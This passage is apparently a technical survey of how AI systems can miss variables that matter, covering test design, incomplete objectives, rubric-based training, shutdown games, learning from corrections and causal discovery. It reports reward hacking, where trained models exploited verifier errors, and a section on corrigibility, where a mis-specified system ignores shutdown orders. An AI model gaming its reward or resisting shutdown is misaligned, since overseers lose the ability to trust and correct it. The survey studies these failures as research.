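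The model may well have been unaware until the form asked for missing concepts, just as Watson did not think of an intruder until a question prompted him. If so, the form remedies unawareness, and a tester would have to observe what the model did without the form to find out whether it had been unaware. Certificates may still help decide what to search for, although Sahoo has not yet tested them in a working search system.

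### A better test

A test of unawareness should use a variable that matters and that the model knows enough to think of. The variable should not appear in the prompt or in any list of options given to the model. The test also needs a control in which the same variable doesn't matter.

Suppose a user writes that they are driving a removal truck across town, and that the river road takes 20 minutes and the ring road 25. They ask which road to take. The tester's hidden notes record that the truck is 4 metres high and a bridge over the river road has 3.5 metres of clearance. The problem looks complete, and the obvious answer is the river road. The control is identical except that the user is driving a small car.

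| Version | Does the bridge matter? | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Removal truck | Yes | Asks about low bridges, or recommends the river road only if the truck will fit |
| Small car | No | Recommends the river road |

Premise masking would discard the truck version because it still seems solvable. But the truck version is a fair test of the model, because many people know that trucks can be too tall for bridges.

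The tester can determine whether the bridge matters by comparing two heights, without relying on anyone's judgement. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) shows why this is important. It tried to detect a trained constraint from the ingredients missing from a model's recipes, but a Scandinavian salmon recipe has no soy sauce whether or not a constraint has ruled it out. The paper recommends tasks where inspection alone settles whether the constraint applies. Similarly, a model that doesn't mention bridges to the driver of a small car may simply have judged them irrelevant.

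The test could run as follows:

1. In a separate conversation, ask whether a truck can be too tall for a bridge. If the model doesn't know, it lacks the relevant knowledge, and its results belong in a separate group.
2. Give the model each version many times in fresh conversations, without suggesting that anything is missing. Let it respond freely, but make each question cost something so that it can't profit from asking about everything.
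3. Record how often it raises the bridge's height in each version. Whoever marks the responses should not know which version the model saw.
4. If it doesn't raise the issue in the truck version, run the test by mention described earlier, naming bridges without giving a height.

The score is the share of truck responses that bring up the bridge's height minus the share of car responses that do. A model that brings it up 80% of the time for trucks and 70% for cars scores only 0.10. One that brings it up 50% of the time for trucks and 5% for cars scores 0.45, although it misses more of the low bridges. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" should count separately, as a sign that the model suspects a gap it can't identify.

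Li, Zhang and colleagues score their pairs in the same way, based on how often a model chooses the cautious action. GPT-5.4 chose that action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% when it did not, for a score of 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better at 0.88.

Their results also show that a test without a close control can be misleading. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised the share of prompts it answered correctly every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the carefully matched pairs, the same instruction lowered its score by 0.04, because the model applied constraints more often where they didn't belong.

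A full test would need many scenarios from different fields, and its designers would have to replace them regularly because models can learn published ones. Accident investigators often find a factor that the people who planned the work had overlooked, so their reports would be a good source of variables that the test's designers would not think of themselves.

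## Objectives that leave out a variable

A system can have all the relevant facts and still leave out something people care about. Suppose a high dose of a drug works for 90% of patients and makes 50% drowsy, while a low dose works for 80% and makes 10% drowsy. A patient values recovery at 100 points and would give up *w* points to avoid drowsiness. The high dose is then worth 90 − 0.5*w* and the low dose 80 − 0.1*w*, so the low dose is better for any patient whose *w* is above 25.

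If a system's objective includes both recovery and drowsiness but *w* is unknown, the system can ask the patient how much drowsiness would bother them. If the objective includes only recovery, the system always chooses the high dose, even if it predicts drowsiness perfectly. Learning more about how much patients value recovery wouldn't help.

### Optimising an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much damage an omission like this can do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

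- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
- The attributes share limited resources, so raising any of them uses some up.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective rises with every listed attribute and ignores the others.
- The robot keeps going until its objective is as high as possible, or as close to that as it can get.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute its objective omits must be at its lowest value. If one were not, the robot could raise its objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a listed one, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the objective doesn't penalise the omitted attribute.

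The result holds for any weighting of the listed attributes, so uncertainty about the weights gives no protection. A robot that averages over many possible weightings still maximises an objective that leaves out the unlisted attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. A simpler version has two attributes, advertising revenue *a* and community well-being *b*, where neither can be negative and *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100. The person's utility is *a* + *b*, but the system's objective is only *a*.

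| Stage | Revenue | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early gains | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Past the best point | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Optimising revenue helps at first, because an extra unit of revenue lowers well-being by only about 0.3 units. When revenue reaches 9.6, an extra unit lowers well-being by about 3.4 units, but the objective does not include that loss.

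The loss is limited here because well-being cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose the constraint were 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 16 and the system started at *a* = *b* = 3, with a utility of 6. Revenue could never exceed 4, so it would gain less than one point in total, but every cut in well-being would still raise it slightly. If well-being could fall to −10, utility would end at about −6, and if it could fall to −100, at about −96.

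### When an omission does little harm

The harm depends on these assumptions. In the first example, if a rule kept well-being at 8 or above, the system would stop at a revenue of 6, and utility would be higher than at the start. If revenue and well-being did not compete for resources, raising revenue would not lower well-being.

Another remedy is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid affecting what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

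They also consider letting the person change the list as the robot works. At each stage, the person lists the attributes where extra resources would add the most utility. Utility then rises, provided that the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. In the example, revenue belongs on the list until both attributes reach 7.1, when the person should stop the system. This person knows what they care about but can't write it all down, whereas a designer who had never thought of well-being would not know when to stop the system.

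### Rubrics for language models

Developers now train language models with *rubrics*, which are sets of weighted criteria for judging a response. A second model, the verifier, checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models on medical and scientific questions. Some of the apparent progress came from mistakes by the verifier. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the model had newly received credit for early in training, and 65% later. With a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

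A better verifier did not fix the rubrics' omissions. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges assessing overall quality without them preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The evidence that the rubrics caused this is correlational, and the judges without rubrics were also language models, which may overlook things too.

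A model can get worse on a quality even when its objective includes a criterion for it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a small Qwen model on chat and found that its conciseness scores fell as its total rubric score rose. The rubric included conciseness, but other criteria outweighed it. Giving each broad dimension of quality equal weight raised the model's average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. However, reweighting cannot restore a dimension that the rubric omits, and each prompt's rubric covered only two to five dimensions.

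The same limit applies to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which scores the model on a random selection of the criteria so that it can't tailor its responses to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training.

Users also leave out requirements when they instruct agents. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks with unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy, that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the tasks.

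### Lava that nobody planned for

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written objective as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a definitive statement of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice had not considered.

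Their method is to find the objectives that would have led to good behaviour in the places Alice had in mind. None of those places contained lava, so her choice of objective gives no evidence of how she values it, and a large penalty for lava fits as well as a large reward.

Uncertainty about the penalty isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that crossing the lava saves four steps, worth 4 points, and that the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. On average, crossing is worth 4 points more than going around, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. The robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plans for the worst case, in which crossing loses 6 points, so it goes around, but it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

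The protection also depends on what the robot's sensors tell it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the first three of these cases, and the fourth follows from how the method works:

| What the robot receives | What happens at the lava |
|---|---|
| A feature that indicates lava | The weight on lava is uncertain, so the robot avoids it |
| Raw sensor readings, with no lava feature | The readings look unfamiliar, so the robot still largely avoids it |
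| Labels from a classifier that knows only grass, dirt and target | The classifier gives lava a familiar label, and the robot enters it more often |
| The same readings for lava as for dirt | Every possible objective treats lava as dirt, so the robot crosses |

In the last case, the robot has the same problem as the dosing system with no supplement field. Its uncertainty covers every possible weight on each feature, but none of its features distinguishes lava from dirt.

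The set of possible objectives can also be too narrow when the sensors register lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define objectives as weighted sums of features, and note that if the features were only red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum would represent Alice's wishes well. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method further but still took the set of possible objectives as given.

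### Whether an uncertain system accepts correction

Some researchers hoped that uncertainty about human preferences would also lead a system to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action, a person who knows their own preferences will allow it only when it is good, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by proposing the action and letting the person switch it off.

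This holds whenever the person decides correctly and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. It can also hold when the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, proposing is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 40%. But a robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking, and does worse if the person might wrongly stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that uncertainty is necessary when people are not fully rational.

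Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that the argument relies on the system having a correct model of what it is uncertain about. In his game, continuing is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and the system knows that it is uncertain which. But there is a one in ten chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system treat the possible values as 2 and 54. Both are positive, so nothing the system could learn about which one is right would make stopping look better, and it ignores the order to shut down.

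The faulty system therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The most anyone can gain in a game is 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. If programmers hard-code the system to obey the shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. Even then, a faulty system may avoid situations where the person can give the order.

Omitting a feature can have the same effect as the sign error. Suppose an operator tells the content recommender to stop because well-being is collapsing. The recommender may be uncertain how much revenue matters, but in all its hypotheses more revenue is better and well-being is absent, so it can explain the order only as a mistake.

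Carey concludes that this approach is reliable only if the system is uncertain about "all things that could possibly matter." *Human Control* (2023) gives a more formal set of sufficient conditions for accepting shutdown. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed, which fails if the human is reacting to something the agent cannot observe.

Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a related approach, with separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task. Neither approach relies on the system being uncertain about the right things.

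### Orders that the list cannot explain

A person's orders can reveal that a system's objective is missing a feature. If a doctor orders the low dose for a patient, a system whose objective includes only recovery cannot explain the order, because the high dose is better for any positive weight on recovery.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that inferred a person's preferences from past orders and disobeyed when another action seemed better. When its model of those preferences lacked relevant features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model had extra, irrelevant features instead, the robot was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

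They also devised a test for missing features. The robot follows the first ten orders and checks whether its list of features could explain each order taken individually. If the list often fails to do so, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

Carey found a case that the test misses. Suppose the person always orders the better of two actions, but the system's model treats both as the same action. The system predicts every order perfectly and passes the test, but then carries out the worse action every time.

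*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, presents a more gradual test for robot arms that people guide or push by hand. The robot estimates how close a person's input is to the best possible behaviour under each setting of its weights. If the input seems far from the best under every setting, the robot has low confidence that its features can explain it, so it changes its weights less, or not at all, instead of attributing the correction to the wrong feature.

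Twelve people showed a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which was on the robot's list of features, ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which were not on the list, confidence was low. But from a different starting position, some people who were avoiding their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot became confident that they cared about the laptop and did not detect the missing feature. More varied demonstrations reduced this confidence.

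Low confidence can also wrongly suggest that a feature is missing. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured moving it down immediately. The robot had the right feature but classed their demonstrations as poor.

The next step was to learn the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had the robot ask for help when its confidence was low:

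1. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak.
2. After several such movements, the robot trains a small neural network to give each position a value for the new feature.
3. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to adjust the weight.

The network can learn only from what the robot records, which in these experiments was the positions of objects and joints and the orientation of the hand. A person could teach the robot to keep away from a laptop, but not to be more careful when the coffee is hot, because the robot did not record temperature.

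*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature that is missing entirely from one that the robot has learned but cannot apply in a new setting. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot ask about features that vary widely between demonstrations, because this variation suggests that people have not shown clearly what they want. This helps when the robot is uncertain how much weight to give a feature, but the feature must already be on the robot's list.

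Xia and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They take a general score that predicts which responses people would prefer, and subtract the part they can predict from the rubric scores. The remainder may reflect qualities that the rubric omits, so they add it to the reward. On chat tasks, this worked better than using either score alone or adding the two. However, the remainder has no label, so developers still don't know which criterion is missing. It also cannot include a quality that the general score overlooks.

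Asking people to explain their choices can provide the label. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a language model to condense people's stated reasons into a short list of named dimensions, including some that automated methods had missed.

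## Whether feedback reveals a missing variable

When no one is there to explain a correction, a system has to learn from the results of its actions, and those results may never reveal that a variable is missing. Halpern and colleagues study when the results do reveal this, using an agent that has beliefs about causes, acts on those beliefs and observes what happens.

### Causal models and surprises

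In their framework, a *causal model* is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. A few variables instead get their values by chance from outside the model. An action is an *intervention*, in which the agent sets some variables, overriding their equations, and then observes others. The agent doesn't know the true model, M*, so it divides its credence among several candidates. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, counting both the immediate payoff and the value of what it may learn.

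After each observation, the agent updates its beliefs:

1. It drops every causal model that could not have produced the observation.
2. If any model it had considered possible remains, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's credence by the probability that model gave to the observation and then rescaling.
3. If none remains, it moves to a fallback belief about the other models. The theorist specifies a fallback in advance for every set of models that might be left.

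In the third case, the agent is surprised because it has observed something it had given probability zero. The agent doesn't plan for surprises or know what its fallback beliefs are.

A *steady state* is a combination of beliefs and an action in which the action is the best one given the beliefs, and its results never change them. The agent therefore repeats the action for ever. In symbols, let B be the agent's current beliefs and V(a, B) the value of action a given those beliefs. Let o(a, u) be what the agent observes under M* when it takes action a and the chance variables have values u. Then (B, a) is a steady state if

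- V(a, B) ≥ V(a′, B) for every available action a′, and
- updating B on o(a, u) leaves B unchanged for every u with positive probability.

Neither condition requires B to be true.

### The governor and the tribe

In the first example, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, unaware that people may breed them. Each unit of the snake population costs him 2, and paying the hunters costs 1.

| Action | Snakes he expects | Utility he expects | Actual snakes | Actual utility |
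|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Bounty | 0 | −1 | 2 | −5 |

He offers the bounty because −1 is better than −2. People hunt snakes as he expected, but the population rises to 2, which his model ruled out. He then adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty, reaching a steady state. If he had never offered a bounty, the population would have stayed at 1, as both models predict, and he would have remained unaware of breeding.

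The second example is an imaginary tribe that prays every morning in the belief that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe assigns a value of 9 to praying and 0 to not praying. The sun rises after every prayer, so the tribe's beliefs never change. It could discover its mistake by skipping a prayer, but it sees no reason to try.

The tribe is misspecified rather than unaware, since its model includes both prayer and sunrise. If it were merely uncertain, it might experiment by skipping a prayer. Suppose a sunrise adds 10 to the tribe's utility and a prayer lowers it by 1, which fits the values above, and the tribe gives a 10% chance to the sun rising without prayer. Skipping one prayer lowers that day's expected utility from 9 to 1, a loss of 8. If the sun rises, the tribe can stop praying and gain 1 on every later day. If it values each day at 99% of the day before, those gains are worth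 99 in total. A 10% chance of them is worth 9.9, which is more than the loss of 8, so the experiment is worthwhile. If the tribe gave the sun no chance of rising without prayer, it would expect to lose 9 and gain nothing.

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent who uses one model at a time and switches to a rival only if the rival fits the data better by a set margin. A wrong model can last even against the true one if its predictions match the results of the actions it leads the agent to take. For example, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never see evidence that they are wrong, while extremely optimistic ones invest and gradually learn.

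*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) extends the idea to games and distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds them. In one example, an employer delegates a job without knowing about one of the employee's options. The employee takes that option, which leaves the employer with nothing, and the next time she does the job herself. If she had done the job herself from the start, she would never have discovered the option. Schipper calls a game *self-confirming* when rational play no longer changes anyone's view of it, and shows that the players' views can still differ at that point.

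### An agent that never settles

When chance plays no part and the true model is among those the agent can fall back on, Halpern and colleagues prove that its behaviour always reaches a steady state. Every change of belief eliminates a model, and there are only finitely many. Their third example shows that this can fail when outcomes are random. The agent chooses between right and left, and believes that one of two models is true, although both are false:

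| Model | Chance of success on the right | Chance of success on the left |
|---|---|---|
| R | 75% | 50% |
| L | 50% | 75% |
| True model | 50% | 50% |

Suppose she favours R and chooses right. She succeeds half the time, as L predicts. Each success multiplies the odds of L against R by 2/3 and each failure multiplies them by 2, so one of each multiplies them by 4/3. If she starts at three to one in favour of R, four successes and four failures are enough to make her favour L. She then chooses left until her results there gradually lead her to favour R again, and she keeps switching forever.

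*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* reports that an agent may keep switching between actions forever, even though the share of time spent on each action converges. In this example, each share approaches one half, where the two models fit the data equally badly.

This agent is never surprised, because both of her models allow success and failure on every attempt, so the rule for surprises never applies. But she is overconfident. Whatever her credences, she expects her preferred action to succeed at least 62.5% of the time. Over 400 attempts, she would expect at least 250 successes but get about 200. That shortfall is about five standard deviations, so a calibration check would reveal that something was wrong.

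In this framework, an agent can discover a missing variable only if its own actions produce outcomes that its current model rules out. Real systems often face random outcomes, so they need a looser test, such as whether the results were extremely improbable under the model.

### When the dosing system would notice

As long as one patient in three takes the supplement, the no-field system correctly predicts that the drug will work for 70% of patients. Prescribing the drug to everyone is therefore effectively a steady state, with only small chance changes in the estimate.

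*Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains that a hidden variable can count as noise if it affects only one variable in the model, but is much more troublesome if it affects two or more. The supplement affects only whether the drug works. Suppose instead that the system learned from the records of doctors who had asked about supplements and given the drug only to patients who did not take them. The supplement would then have affected both the treatment and the outcome. The records would show a 90% success rate, so the system would give everyone the drug. The rate would then fall to 70%, which would expose the error.

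If supplement use rises to two-thirds, the drug's success rate falls to 50%. If the true rate were 70%, the chance of 50 or fewer successes among 100 patients would be about 1 in 45,000. A system that checked for such results would soon have strong evidence against its model.

A system that only updates its estimate could take far longer to react. If it has learned the 70% rate from 10,000 patients and weights all patients equally, 100 patients at the new rate lower its estimate to 69.8%. The estimate would fall to 60%, where the alternative looks equally good, only after 10,000 such patients. Giving recent patients more weight would speed this up, but once the system switched to the alternative, it would stop collecting results for the drug. If supplement use then fell back to one in three, the system would keep prescribing the alternative, which works for 60% of patients, when the drug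 would work for 70%.

Designers also have to decide how much surprise should trigger a revision. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes an agent that resumes learning when the same rule fails a set number of times in a row (two in the experiments). This suits a world with fixed rules, but a dosing system that counted every failed treatment as a violation would raise an alarm about once every 14 patients even in the stable population.

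If nothing in an environment happens by chance, and the same action has different effects in what looks like the same situation, then the description of that situation must be missing a variable. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) applies this to unfamiliar video games. Its system records how each type of object responds to each action, and when the effects are inconsistent, it looks for a distinction it has missed. Removing the component that tracks these effects lowered the system's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 78.4% to about 58%. When a drug works for 70% of patients, however, the variation doesn't prove that a variable is missing, because it could be due to chance.

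The data that would reveal the missing variable may also be gone. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) discusses *attentional stability*, in which people keep only the data that their theory treats as relevant, so they never test the theory against the rest. For example, a hospital that stored only its overall success rate would not notice that most failures came from one clinic where the supplement was popular.

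### Where the new model comes from

The governor moves straight to the true model after his surprise because Halpern and colleagues included it in his fallback beliefs. This is a strong assumption, since he observes more hunting and more snakes but never the breeding, and that evidence also fits other explanations. He might conclude, for instance, that hunting drives cobras from the fields into the city. He would still withdraw the bounty, the population would return to 1, and he would reach a steady state while believing the wrong explanation.

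In the true model, hunting without breeding reduces the snake population to zero, so sending soldiers to hunt the snakes would be a better policy. He would reject it if he mistakenly thought that hunting itself was to blame.

Schipper's employer has an easier task, because she sees the employee take the option she had overlooked. Ba's agent also gets its rival models from the theorist. Ba finds that if the number of rival models is unlimited, the agent may drop even the true model for one that happens to fit past data better, so supplying more rivals doesn't fully solve the problem.

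An agent can learn of a missing variable from an expert. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that cannot observe variables it is unaware of but can notice contradictions. Suppose a pharmacist recommends different drugs for two patients with identical records. The agent can ask what differed between the patients without having any idea of the answer. It also asks for help when no function of its known variables can explain its rewards.

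Innes and Lascarides prove that this agent eventually performs nearly as well as possible, within the expert's tolerance for mistakes. But their expert knows everything relevant, is never wrong, and volunteers advice only when the agent performs badly enough. In a simulation of coffee fetching, a robot with a tolerant expert typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because its performance was already acceptable.

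Language models are another source of candidates because they cover a broad range of concepts. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *EvoSCM* (2026), a language model maintains several causal models, predicts the result of each experiment and revises the models when predictions fail, adding a hidden variable if necessary. On a set of simulated physics problems, this raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate from 7% to 56%. However, the list of observable variables stays fixed, so the method can propose a hidden cause but cannot add a new measurement.

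*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate test. Its agent works with office software where actions can have hidden effects, such as changing a record's priority. When results don't match the agent's expectations, it proposes a hidden rule and tests it in a fresh copy of the environment before relying on it. A hospital can't test a rule on copies of its patients, but it could start asking new patients about supplements.

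Finding the missing variable is only part of the task. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, gave nine language models 80 simulated systems to investigate, many with hidden variables. The models had a limited budget for experiments and had to write equations that predicted the results of new experiments. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the others each solved between 17 and 24. In 55% of the failed investigations, the model had collected enough data to fit the right equations.

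Four of the models then tried 18 of the systems again with every hidden variable recorded. They succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 when the variables were hidden, so even with the data they often failed to work out what the variables did. A revision that explains past results can also make predictions of new ones worse. In one case, DeepSeek's new equations cut the error on its existing data by 76% but raised the error on new tests from 0.29 to 126.

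Agents can also fix a problem without understanding it, as the governor might. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find a fault in simulated gene networks and then correct its effects. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected the effects in all 20 networks but identified the fault in only 55%. Across seven models, 91% of the relevant sessions included an experiment that could distinguish the true fault from a rival, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis.

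The main difficulty was predicting what each possible fault would cause. When given those predictions, the models chose correctly between two faults 88–100% of the time, compared with 51–74% without them. The genes and signals were all known to the models, so this was a test of reasoning under uncertainty. But an unaware system needs the same skill, because it can recognise a surprising result only if it has worked out what its current model predicts.

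## Acting when the model may be incomplete

The governor who paid for dead cobras did not doubt his model until the snakes multiplied. A more cautious governor might have expected something to go wrong without being able to say what. Even a suspicion this vague should affect what an agent does.

### A value for the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add "none of the above" to the outcomes an agent has thought of. Their example is a choice between an established medicine and a newly approved one. Each may succeed, fail, or do something nobody has imagined. With three possible outcomes for each medicine, there are nine states, and the agent can fully describe only four of them.

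The agent assigns a probability to each state and a utility to "none of the above", which reflects whether it faces the unknown with fear or excitement. Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The established medicine succeeds 70% of the time, and after years of its use the agent is convinced that it will have no unforeseen effects. The new medicine has a 72% chance of success, an 18% chance of failure and a 10% chance of something unforeseen. If the unforeseen outcome has utility *v*, the expected utility is 0.72 + 0.1*v* for the new medicine and 0.70 for the established one. The agent should take the new medicine if *v* is above −0.2 and the established one if *v* is below −0.2.

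An observer could in principle work out both numbers from the agent's choices. To find the probability, the observer offers a prize that the agent wins if something outside the list happens, then looks for a lottery with known odds that the agent likes equally well. The utility is harder to find because every bet must be possible to settle, and nobody can deliver "an outcome you have not thought of" if no such outcome turns up. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets to promise such an outcome only in states where one turns up.

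Choices can also reveal the suspicion when it is unstated. Suppose a patient would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but takes the old one. These choices would contradict each other if success and failure were the only outcomes he had in mind. They make sense if he fears some other outcome, as in the example when *v* is below −0.2.

A catch-all such as "none of the above" cannot represent the missing supplement field, because "works" and "fails" already cover every patient. Karni and Vierø also leave the discovery of new actions for later work.

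### A chance of surprise

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern and colleagues extend their model of causal beliefs to an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete. For each action *a*, the agent has a probability ξ(*a*) that the result will be one that its current beliefs rule out. It also has a value *v*\* for such a surprise, which includes everything that may follow from it. The value of an action is then

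V(*a*) = ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (expected payoff now + δ × value of continuing tomorrow)

where δ is the weight the agent gives to tomorrow relative to today.

For the tribe that prays for the sun to rise, each day of prayer is worth 9. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, praying forever is worth 900. If the tribe skips one prayer and its model is right, it loses that day's 9 and gets 891. Suppose it thinks a surprise would be worth 1,000, which happens to be the value of a sunrise every day without the effort of praying. If it assigns probability ξ to a surprise, skipping a prayer is worth 1,000ξ + 891(1 − ξ), which exceeds 900 once ξ is above about 8%. But if the tribe thinks a surprise would be worth no more than 900, it has no reason to skip, however likely it thinks a surprise is.

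This tribe cannot say what it might learn, so it cannot derive either number from its beliefs about the sun, as a merely uncertain tribe could. Halpern and colleagues treat both numbers as the agent's own guesses and leave open how the agent should revise ξ after an uneventful day.

Past experience can help estimate ξ. A hospital that had to add a field to its form in three of the last ten years might reasonably put the chance of another addition next year at about 30%. But past discoveries are not always a reliable guide to how many remain. As Karni and Vierø note, each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to find, while the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions. Their theory allows the probability of further surprises to fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery.

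The value of a surprise is harder to estimate, because a missing field may be trivial or may determine whether patients live. Karni and Vierø discuss an alternative by Grant and Quiggin that needs no such estimate. It ranks actions that could lead to a favourable surprise first, actions without surprises second, and actions that could lead to an unfavourable surprise last. Under this rule, however, even a very unlikely unfavourable surprise is enough to rank an action below every action without surprises.

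### Searching for missing actions

An agent can look for what its model is missing instead of putting a value on it. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows it may be unaware of some of its possible actions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of repeated choice. In each state the agent picks an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state with certain probabilities. For the no-field dosing system, phoning the patient would be a missing action.

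The agent has one extra action, called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring would mean thinking. Let D(*j*, *t*) be the probability that the *t*-th attempt to explore in a state reveals a new action, given that the agent has yet to discover *j* actions in that state and every earlier attempt there has failed.

How the probability D changes over time depends on the kind of search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out. A mathematician looking for a proof may become less hopeful with each failure, because there may be no proof. If the agent tests possible actions at random, D stays the same.

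Suppose exactly one action is missing and D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. The probability that all of the first *t* attempts fail is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1))

The probability that the search fails is always above one half, so the agent will probably never find the missing action, however long it searches. Knowing that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring doesn't help.

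Now suppose D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1), so that the first three attempts succeed with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(*t* + 1)

After 99 attempts it is 1 in 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. The table compares these two searches with one in which every attempt has a 5% chance.

| Failed attempts | Probability if D = 1/(*t* + 1)² | Probability if D = 1/(*t* + 1) | Probability if D = 5% |
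|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% | 63% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

The cases differ in the sum of the discovery probabilities, D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on, which never exceeds about 0.64 in the first case but grows without limit in the other two. Halpern, Rong and Saxena prove that this sum determines whether an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm learns to do so. If it is finite and no single attempt is certain to make a discovery, no algorithm can guarantee coming close to the best reward. The second result assumes that a missing action could be better than all the known ones and that there are at least two states. With only one state, the sum uses the actual number of missing actions in place of 1.

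The proof compares the probability of repeated failure with the sum, S, of the discovery probabilities so far:

- Since 1 − *x* is never more than e⁻ˣ, the probability that every attempt fails is at most e⁻ˢ. If S grows without limit, this goes to zero.
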